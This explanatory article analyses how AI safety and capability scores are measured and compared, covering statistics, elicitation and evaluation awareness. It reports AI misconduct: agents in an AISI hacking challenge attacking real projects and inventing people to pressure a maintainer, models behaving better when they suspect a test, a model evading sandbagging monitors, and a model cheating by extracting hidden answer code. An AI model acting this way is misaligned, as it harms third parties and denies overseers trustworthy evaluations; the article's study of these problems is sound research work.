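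The choice of tasks can affect a safety score just as much. On the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, where a higher score is better, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says much of Astra's gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Those are good habits, but a benchmark with fewer such tasks might have shown a much smaller gap. Mowshowitz himself considers Astra "pretty misaligned", partly because it tends to go beyond what users ask for.

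### How the answers are marked

The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard reports two measures from the same runs. The pass rate counts only tasks that the model completed in full, while the score gives partial credit. The choice between them can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Pass rate | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |
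| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (Codex) | 29.5% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly higher than MiniMax M3.1 Flash on completed tasks but more than ten points lower on partial credit. Partial credit suits a user who will finish the work, but someone who can't check the work is better off with a strict pass rate. OpenAI's 5.5-point lead over Fable is measured in partial credit, so it doesn't show which model completed more tasks.

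On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, a submission with a material factual error gets zero on the main measure, IBTimes UK reports. This rule makes sense for legal work because one invented citation can ruin a document. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. Under such a rule, two models of similar general skill can get very different scores if one makes small factual slips more often.

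Agents' Last Exam uses fixed programs that check each result against a hidden answer. Where a task has no single right answer, developers often ask another AI model to grade the responses. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade answers to the research questions in FrontierScience, so its own model graded both OpenAI's models and their competitors. That is a reason to want a second grader, though it doesn't prove bias. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. If he is right, its scores from AI graders will overstate its usefulness.

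In safety tests, failures can be so rare that the grader's mistakes make up much of the result. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 requests, and Model A gives 20 harmful answers while Model B gives 5. A grader that catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless answers by mistake will count about 30 for A and 15 for B, reducing a fourfold difference to a twofold one. A grader that instead misses half the harmful answers would count 10 for A, which would look like an improvement if A's developer had used a stricter grader for the previous model.

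### One attempt or a hundred

Testers can count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in several attempts, or only if it succeeds every time. The first rule raises a capability score and the second lowers it. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of financial work with spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 62.5% to 91%. It would be about 62.5% if the model always got the same questions right and always failed the others, and about 91% if it had the same chance on every question, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. A rival that scores 75% on single attempts might therefore be better or worse than Astra.

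For attacks, the number of attempts can change the result even more. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's protections works with probability *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Now take two invented system cards. Developer A reports that 1% of single attacks succeed. Developer B reports that 40% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts. B's model looks forty times worse, but the formula gives a different ranking:

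| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1%** | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | **40%** |

The developers published the figures in bold, and the rest come from the formula. For B, it gives *p* = 1 − 0.6^(1/100), or about 0.5%. B is more robust at every number of attempts, and A's card looked better only because A's developer stopped after one attempt.

This depends on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance and that the attempts are independent. Real attacks can break it in both directions:

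- **The same weakness decides every attempt.** Suppose 1% of A's test scenarios contain a flaw that always lets the attacker in, and the other 99% are completely secure. Repetition then achieves nothing, and A's rate after 100 attempts is still 1%. In that case A's model is more robust than B's against persistent attackers.
- **The attacker learns.** If the chance starts at 1% and doubles after every 25 attempts, the attacker succeeds within 100 attempts about 98% of the time, well above the 63% in the table.
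- **The developer intervenes.** If it closes an account after ten failed attacks, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance against A's model. The 100-attempt figure then matters mainly for attackers who can open many accounts.

The formula can show that two figures aren't comparable, but it can't reliably convert one into the other. It is better to measure how both models' results change with the number of attempts, for example at 1, 10 and 100, using attackers with the same skill and the same permission to adapt.

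### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. They choose a good harness, set a high effort level and a large budget, write better prompts, fix broken tools and sometimes give the model extra training for the task. This work can raise a score a lot. In the Provider Adapter result, better handling of the model's memory added 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model.

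Weak elicitation makes a dangerous capability look smaller than it is. A model that builds a working attack under fair conditions has shown that it can, even if it fails in later tests. When a model fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have done enough to draw it out. A low score is therefore evidence that the capability is absent only if the testers tried hard to elicit it.

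Developers also have a stronger incentive to get high scores on some tests than on others. A poor setup on a coding benchmark can lose the company customers, so it has good reason to find the best one. On a test of bioweapons knowledge, however, a low score can spare the company expensive safeguards or a delayed release. This can bias the results even if nobody cheats, because staff may stop improving the setup once the score is comfortably below the threshold.

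Comparing scores can penalize the more careful developer. Suppose two models are equally able to automate cyberattacks, and both companies treat a score of 50% on the same test as dangerous. One company spends two months on its harness and gets 55%, and the other spends a week and gets 35%. The first model looks more dangerous and gets stronger safeguards, although only the testers' effort differed.

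In 2025, Anthropic scored Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 21% on a test where METR had obtained 51%. Anthropic attributed its lower score to infrastructure problems. That may well be correct, in which case nobody chose to make the model look weak. But faulty infrastructure understates a dangerous capability just as much as a careless prompt does, and a reader who had only Anthropic's figure would have put the model's success rate at less than half of METR's.

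The same problem affects tests of safeguards and propensity, where testers who write unimaginative scenarios will find less misconduct. A low failure rate is more trustworthy when the developer says how long the testers worked, what tools they had and whether the rate was still rising when they stopped. For a dangerous capability, if an outside group gets a higher score from the same version in a valid test, the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do. Averaging the two scores would understate the capability, because the developer's lower score reflects a failure to elicit it fully.

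## Whether a difference between two scores is larger than chance

Two developers could run the same test in the same way and still get different scores by luck. A test contains a limited number of questions, and a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. If two models each give harmful answers to 4% of all requests of some kind, one might score 3% on a test and the other 5%. Before looking for the cause of a gap, a reader should check whether luck could have produced it.

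### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts standard methods from other sciences to tests of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole set, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions, it is

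SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose Model A gives harmful responses to 3% of 200 prompts and Model B to 5% of 200. The standard errors are about 1.2 points for A and 1.5 points for B. When two models are tested separately, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE(difference) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

which here is about 2.0 points. The gap between the models is also 2 points, so it is about as large as the error that luck typically produces. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from −1.8 to +5.8 points. B could be nearly six points worse than A, or slightly better.

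How many prompts would settle it? The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. That requires

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

prompts for each model. With only 200, the test would detect a true gap of this size about one time in six. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts, because the gap is squared in the formula.

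Anthropic's sandbox test from November is large enough to separate some models. Help Net Security gives rates for two more Claude models alongside those for the Mythos line. The standard errors below assume 1,800 independent scenarios for each model:

| Model | Rate | Difference from Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
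| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 17.9 points | 1.0 points |

The test gives no reason to think that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 points would take about 120,000 scenarios per model. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 is almost the same size as the one in the invented example, but here it is three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the improvement over Mythos 5.1.

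A standard error measures only sampling variation. Two scores can also differ because the models were run in different harnesses, one grader was more lenient, or one model behaved well because it suspected a test. So a gap can be far larger than chance would explain without meaning that one model is safer.

### Giving both models the same questions

If both models answer the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question. This is called pairing. Let *d* be the average difference between the two scores. Its variance, which is the square of its standard error, is

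Var(*d*) = (Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)) / *n*

Var(*a*) and Var(*b*) measure how much each model's score varies from one question to the next. Cov(*a*, *b*), the covariance, is positive when the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. It usually is positive, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. A positive covariance makes the standard error of the difference smaller without requiring more questions. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores by question cuts the variance of the difference in half.

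In the example with 200 prompts, A gave 6 harmful responses and B gave 10. The benefit of pairing depends on how many prompts produced harmful responses from both models:

| Prompts on which both failed | Only A failed | Only B failed | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.6 points |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 points |

In the last row, the 2-point gap is twice its standard error, which would normally count as significant. However, the gap comes from only four prompts, all of which B failed and A passed. If the models were equally safe, each of those prompts would be equally likely to count against either model, and all four would count against the same model one time in eight. The standard error is too crude for counts this small, so an exact calculation is better. Pairing still helps in a larger test. If B fails wherever A does, about 400 prompts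 are enough to detect the gap reliably, instead of the 1,500 needed without pairing.

A paired comparison requires each model's result on each question, so nobody can make one from two ordinary system cards, which usually give only totals. Often the two developers haven't used the same questions anyway. Miller points out that an analyst can still make an unpaired comparison if both developers publish standard errors, even if each tested its model on a different random subset of the questions. That works only if both subsets come from the same pool and the developers ran them in the same way.

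OpenAI's 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam could be real, but the two averages aren't enough to rule out chance. If the scores are roughly 78% on 122 tasks and 73% on 113, the unpaired standard error could be as high as 5.6 points. It is probably lower, because partial credit makes scores vary less than pass-or-fail grading does. Results for individual tasks would allow a paired comparison on the 113 shared tasks, which would probably lower the standard error further.

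### Six runs out of ten against three

Tests of long tasks often have very few runs because each one is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks on simulated company networks. An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a late checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

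Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the models were equally capable and the nine successes were scattered at random among the twenty runs, a split at least as uneven as six to three, in either direction, would occur about 37% of the time. This figure is the *p*-value, and statisticians usually want it below 5% before they call a difference significant. Mythos Preview would have needed nine successes against GPT-5.5's three to meet that threshold.

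The result doesn't show that the models are equal either. If their true success rates were 60% and 30%, a tester would need about 40 runs of each, or 80 in total, to detect the difference reliably. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its experiments on these networks, so that many runs would be costly.

Ten runs can be enough to show that a model is able to carry out an attack at all. The same checkpoint completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before. Ranking two models takes many more runs because it depends on how often each succeeds.

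AISI also recorded how many of the 32 steps each model completed. This gives more information about each run, since it distinguishes a failure at step 30 from one at step 3. But ten runs still don't count as 320 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck at step 5 never reaches the later steps.

### Results that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each result is independent of the others. Many tests break this assumption. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Statisticians call a group of related questions like this a cluster.

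Miller measured the effect of clustering with Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and the formula that allows for clustering gave 1.34, about three times as much. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

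Safety tests are probably clustered in the same way, because testers often write one scenario and then vary the names, tools or wording. If clustering tripled the standard errors in Anthropic's sandbox test, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 would be about as large as its standard error, but the improvement over Mythos 5.1 would still be clear.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. Averaging them reduces the effect of a model's inconsistency, but doesn't show how the model would do on other questions. On a test of 198 questions, as in one of Miller's examples, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is about 13 points if each model answers each question once. Collecting ten answers per question lowers that to about 7 points, while using ten times as many questions instead would lower it to about 4.

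An incident at AISI shows how much clustering can change the strength of a safety result. The institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI attributed 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

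The difference between 17 actions and two is weaker evidence than it looks because the actions weren't independent. An agent that decides to deceive a maintainer may create several false identities, send messages and conceal what it did, and each of these could count as a separate action. AISI says that the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. It is better to count runs, since each run is a fresh start in which the model either goes beyond its task or doesn't.

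A reader also needs to know how many runs each model had. Mythos 5 had 43, Sol had 35, and the other five models had 44 in total. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's.

| What is counted | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | *p*-value if all were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 in 43 runs | 2 in 35 runs | about 0.002 |
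| Runs with at least one action | 9 of 43 (21%) | 1 of 35 (3%) | about 0.02 |

Counting runs makes the evidence considerably weaker but doesn't change its direction. Without the number of runs per model, even the direction would be uncertain. For example, if Mythos 5 had 100 runs and Sol had 10, their rates would be 9% and 10%.

Even the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Suppose only four of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong would have done so without this help. Comparing four in 43 with one in 35 gives a *p*-value of nearly 0.4, which is no stronger evidence of a difference than the result from the simulated network.

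In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended task. This could also explain part of the gap if Mythos 5 got more of those runs than Sol. AISI says that it saw few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this behaviour than Sol in this setup, but the evidence is much weaker than the count of actions suggests.

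Surveys of people can have the same problem. Mowshowitz quotes a result from Anthropic's November card in which 13 of 16 participants in one biology exercise said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. If the participants answered independently, the true share could be from about 54% to 96%. At least some of them worked in teams, and teammates who discussed the task may well have given similar answers, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

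### When a test finds no failures

If a model completes 300 trials without a harmful action, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which is wrong because the test has not proved that the model never fails.

A record of zero failures in 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. If a model fails in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. In general, zero failures in *n* independent trials gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate. To bring that limit down to 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

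A model with no failures can look much better than one with a few without being reliably better. If one model has no failures in 300 trials and another has three in 300, Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.25. A report of "no failures observed" should include the number of trials, and a developer that found no failures in 50 trials shouldn't get more credit than one that found two in 5,000. The first result is consistent with a failure rate of up to almost 6%, while the second gives an estimate of about 0.04%, with an upper limit of roughly 0.14%.

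The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected it to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. More trials of the same kind wouldn't change this, because a model could pass 30,000 tests of whether it deletes files without permission and still send private data to a stranger.

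### Many comparisons at once

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one comparison, but system cards contain dozens. If two models are equally safe and a reader compares them on 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. On 100 tests, about five would show a false difference. A gap reported in a headline because it is the largest is therefore quite likely to be due to chance, and selective publication makes this problem worse.

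The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a difference counts as significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.0025. This is strict and will miss some real differences. Another option is to treat the surprising result as a hypothesis and repeat that one test on new questions, where a difference due to chance will usually shrink or disappear.

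The same criticism applies to the AISI incident. Seven models make 21 pairs, and readers tend to look at the pair in which one model stands out. The *p*-value of 0.02 would be reasonable evidence if someone had chosen Mythos 5 and Sol in advance, but it is much weaker evidence because this pair is the most striking of the 21.

Small changes between versions need the same caution. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models' results on some high-level biology tests "regressed slightly" from those of GPT-6 Astra. Chance alone would produce a slight fall on a few tests among many. OpenAI also says that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but this is reassuring only if the tests were large enough to detect a difference that matters. In the example with 200 prompts, a developer could describe harmful-response rates of 3% and 5% as similar,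 although the second model might really give two-thirds more harmful answers.

### When a test is too easy

Saturation causes the opposite error. When leading models score close to the maximum on a test, a real difference between them can't show up in their scores. This happened to the three OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider's adapter.

AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks includes six that would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The two models might differ greatly on tasks that take an expert a week, but these tasks are too easy to measure that difference. AISI keeps the limit partly because it lowers scores enough that they can still differ between models.

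If two models both score 100% on a safety test, only harder questions can separate them. Adding more questions of the same difficulty will narrow the confidence intervals without showing a difference between the models.

For safety scores near 100%, the failure rate is often more informative than the score. Two models that respond harmlessly to 99.7% and 99.8% of requests look almost identical, but the first gives 50% more harmful responses. Across millions of conversations, that could matter a great deal. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 39,000 prompts per model, so testers usually miss a difference this small even when it is real.

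### Intervals in published results

In 2024, Miller complained that developers usually bold the highest score without testing whether the lead was larger than chance. He named Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as a recent exception, but found fault with some of its confidence intervals. Those for reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta hadn't accounted for several questions sharing a passage. Some others were too wide because Meta had used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on tests that give partial credit.

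AISI handles clustering better in its estimates of how long a hacking task each model can complete. It randomly draws a new set of tasks from the old one, then randomly draws runs within each task, and recalculates the estimate. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks and runs. The upper ends of these ranges are very high for the newest models, a sign that the test has become too easy for them.

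Secondhand reports of test results also tend to omit intervals. Help Net Security gives none for the November sandbox rates, so someone who reads only that article could take the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as seriously as the 2-point gap separating them from Sonnet 5.5. The article does give the number of scenarios, so readers can estimate a rough standard error. Percentages reported with neither an interval nor a number of trials can't support a ranking unless the gap between them is very large.

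## When a model recognises the test or exploits it

Even a large, carefully run test can give a misleading score if the model treats it differently from real work. **Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test understates its misconduct. **Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance, which makes a dangerous skill look weaker than it is. **Cheating** is exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task as intended, which usually makes a skill look stronger than it is.

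Recognising a test and exploiting it don't always occur together. A model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and then behave as it would have anyway. It may also cheat because a shortcut is available, without considering whether it is in a test. Sandbagging nearly always involves some awareness of being tested, because a model that hasn't been told to do badly has to know which results to hold back.

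### How developers measure awareness

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers usually measure awareness by having another AI model search that text for signs that the first model suspects a test. They call such signs verbalized awareness and report the share of runs in which they appear.

This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described the models' awareness of being tested as significant and not always verbalized. The problem may be getting worse at OpenAI, which found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model writes less about its own misconduct, the lack of any mention of a test is probably also weaker evidence that it didn't suspect one.

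The count can also rise without any change in how often the model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments showing test awareness than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. For Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's measures conflicted. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that verbalised awareness was higher than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but that data from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, showed it was lower. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

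Researchers can also look for awareness in the model's internal activity. They identify a pattern that corresponds to a concept and check whether it grows stronger during tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic did this in 2025. Patterns for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training, and they were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Anthropic then used a technique called steering to suppress the patterns and ran the tests again.

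Internal measurements can reveal awareness that the model never mentions, but they are hard to interpret. A pattern that responds to suspicious content might respond just as strongly to a real fraudulent email as to a test. Steering can also fail to remove the awareness. Mowshowitz notes that in Opus 4.6 it reduced what the model said about tests but had little effect on unspoken awareness. A competitor can't repeat the method because it requires access to the model's internals.

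In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both how readily models distinguish a test from real use and how well they can do it. Ability matters because a model that can't tell the two apart is unlikely to be adjusting its behaviour. They placed four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, in the role of a research assistant at an AI company. They could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, so even a single tester couldn't measure verbalized awareness of being tested equally well in both companies' models.

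### What the latest cards report

Both companies' November models showed more awareness of being tested than earlier models. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's account of the card. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, the company believes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic had also reported in Claude Sonnet 5's card that the model verbalized such awareness significantly more than its predecessors.

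These findings don't show whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests more often, because each company compared its new model with its own earlier ones. Published rates wouldn't settle it either unless they came from the same test. The figures for older models vary enormously from one test to another:

| Test | Model | Runs with verbalized awareness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
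| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, xhigh effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 50.6% |
| Anthropic's alignment tests, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 13% |

GPT-6 Astra's rate is five times as high in one test as in another. This table doesn't justify concluding that Sonnet 4.5 was more aware than Astra or that it was much less aware, although a reader could use it to argue either.

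The realism of the scenarios probably explains much of the variation. OpenAI's simulation reused real coding tasks, whereas Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, used scenarios it had built to provoke misconduct. When Anthropic tested ten models with Petri, rewriting the less plausible scenarios and filtering for realism each lowered the awareness rate. A developer that writes more convincing tests will therefore report less awareness for the same model.

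Effort matters too, since a model that reasons for longer has more opportunities to mention a test.

The companies also count slightly different things. OpenAI measures verbalized **metagaming**, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and includes awareness of an alignment test. It also measures **oversight gaming**, where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. The second measure is closer to what a reader needs to know, but it depends on an AI monitor's judgement of the chain of thought, which OpenAI cautions doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

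To get comparable awareness rates, one tester would have to run the same scenarios on both models, with the same judge and full access to both chains of thought. Apollo couldn't do this even for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.

### How awareness can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *a* of cases. Its observed misconduct rate is

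observed rate = *a* × *r*(aware) + (1 − *a*) × *r*(unaware)

where *r*(aware) is its rate in the cases it recognises and *r*(unaware) its rate in the others. The unaware rate is usually the better guide to ordinary use, where a model mostly has no reason to suspect a test.

In this invented example, the last column assumes that a model never misbehaves when it recognises the test:

| | Test recognised | Observed misconduct | Misconduct in unrecognised cases |
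|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1% | 1% / 0.2 = 5% |
| Model B | 20% | 2% | 2% / 0.8 = 2.5% |

Model A has half of B's published rate, but it misbehaves twice as often when it doesn't notice the test.

The ranking reverses only if awareness cuts misconduct by more than about 71% in both models. If awareness has no effect, the misconduct rates when the models are unaware are 1% for A and 2% for B, so A is better. If awareness cuts misconduct by half, those rates are about 1.7% and 2.2%, and A is still better.

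Awareness might also make misconduct more likely, because breaking a rule in a test does no real harm. In that case the unaware rates could be below the observed ones. Without information on how awareness affects each model, the published figures are compatible with an unaware rate anywhere from 0 to 5% for A and from 0 to 2.5% for B.

### Whether awareness improves behaviour

Several experiments suggest that recognising a test often makes a model behave better, though by less than the example assumes. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns related to tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misconduct increased in some cases. But the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness could explain only part of its improvement. The same kind of experiment on Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misconduct, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited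 effects elsewhere.

Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes similar evidence in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by FAR.AI. When Apollo removed the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned a test, covert misconduct increased.

Some of these results may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, the model would also refuse a real criminal's request, because the same suspicion would arise. Suppressing that suspicion would make the model worse at refusing misuse, but this would not show that the original test had overstated its safety. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could easily have tested this hypothesis.

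Evidence from AISI points in the other direction. The institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges, where the agent could attack software projects outside the task. Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

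If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated, the 12% rate overstates the danger in real use. AISI couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its actions, and was running further experiments. It also noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their task. So a model's belief that it is in a simulation isn't much reassurance.

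OpenAI's honeypot test also fits poorly with the assumption that aware models never misbehave. The company hid an off-limits target in some very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra made none. Sol sometimes reasoned about how OpenAI had built the honeypot, but the runs in which it suspected a trap may not be the ones in which it attacked. Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

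### Results with the recognised cases removed

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by reporting misconduct separately for cases with and without signs that the model recognised the test. OpenAI did this in its simulation of coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

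Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. Astra voiced awareness more often than Sol, as the table of rates shows, but if that had produced the improvement, removing those tasks should have made the gap smaller.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. Even if neither model misbehaved when it voiced awareness, Astra's rate in the remaining cases would be about 0.07% and Sol's about 0.14%. Unspoken awareness could still account for the gap, but if Sol recognised 2.8% of the tasks, Astra would have had to recognise about 55%, and never misbehave in those, for the two models to be equally prone to misconduct in the rest.

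That seems unlikely, because the simulation was fairly realistic. OpenAI showed a copy of Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this figure more informative about awareness than the low 0.76% rate in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. The result supports the claim that Astra is better behaved than Sol in this kind of work, though not necessarily elsewhere.

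Apollo's test of the same model is harder to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The formula would erase this gap only if Astra had recognised more than 99% of its runs as tests, even if Sol recognised none. Astra could have recognised that many, because all the runs used one scenario, so any clue that it was a test would appear in every run. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low misconduct rates weren't substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

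### Sandbagging and dangerous skills

If a model recognises a capability test and hides what it can do, readers can't tell from the score alone whether it lacks the skill or is withholding it. The same problem arises when graders count refusals as wrong answers.

When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being detected by monitors designed to catch sandbagging. This doesn't show that Astra tends to underperform without being told to, but it makes a report of no detected sandbagging less reassuring for Astra than for a model that couldn't evade the monitors.

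In November, Mowshowitz worried that a slight fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some biology tests might reflect test awareness and sandbagging. He said this worry came more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores. Chance could also explain the fall, so it is weak evidence that the model deliberately underperformed, and equally weak evidence that it is less dangerous than its predecessor or a rival.

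### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but couldn't give a reliable result because cheating caused too much uncertainty. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version that METR calls "railfree", and Sol's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post about the evaluation.

METR wanted to measure the model's **time horizon**, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, the result depends mostly on the longest tasks, and there are few of those.

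Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same type of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon under three different rules:

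| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's skill if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the upper limit of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

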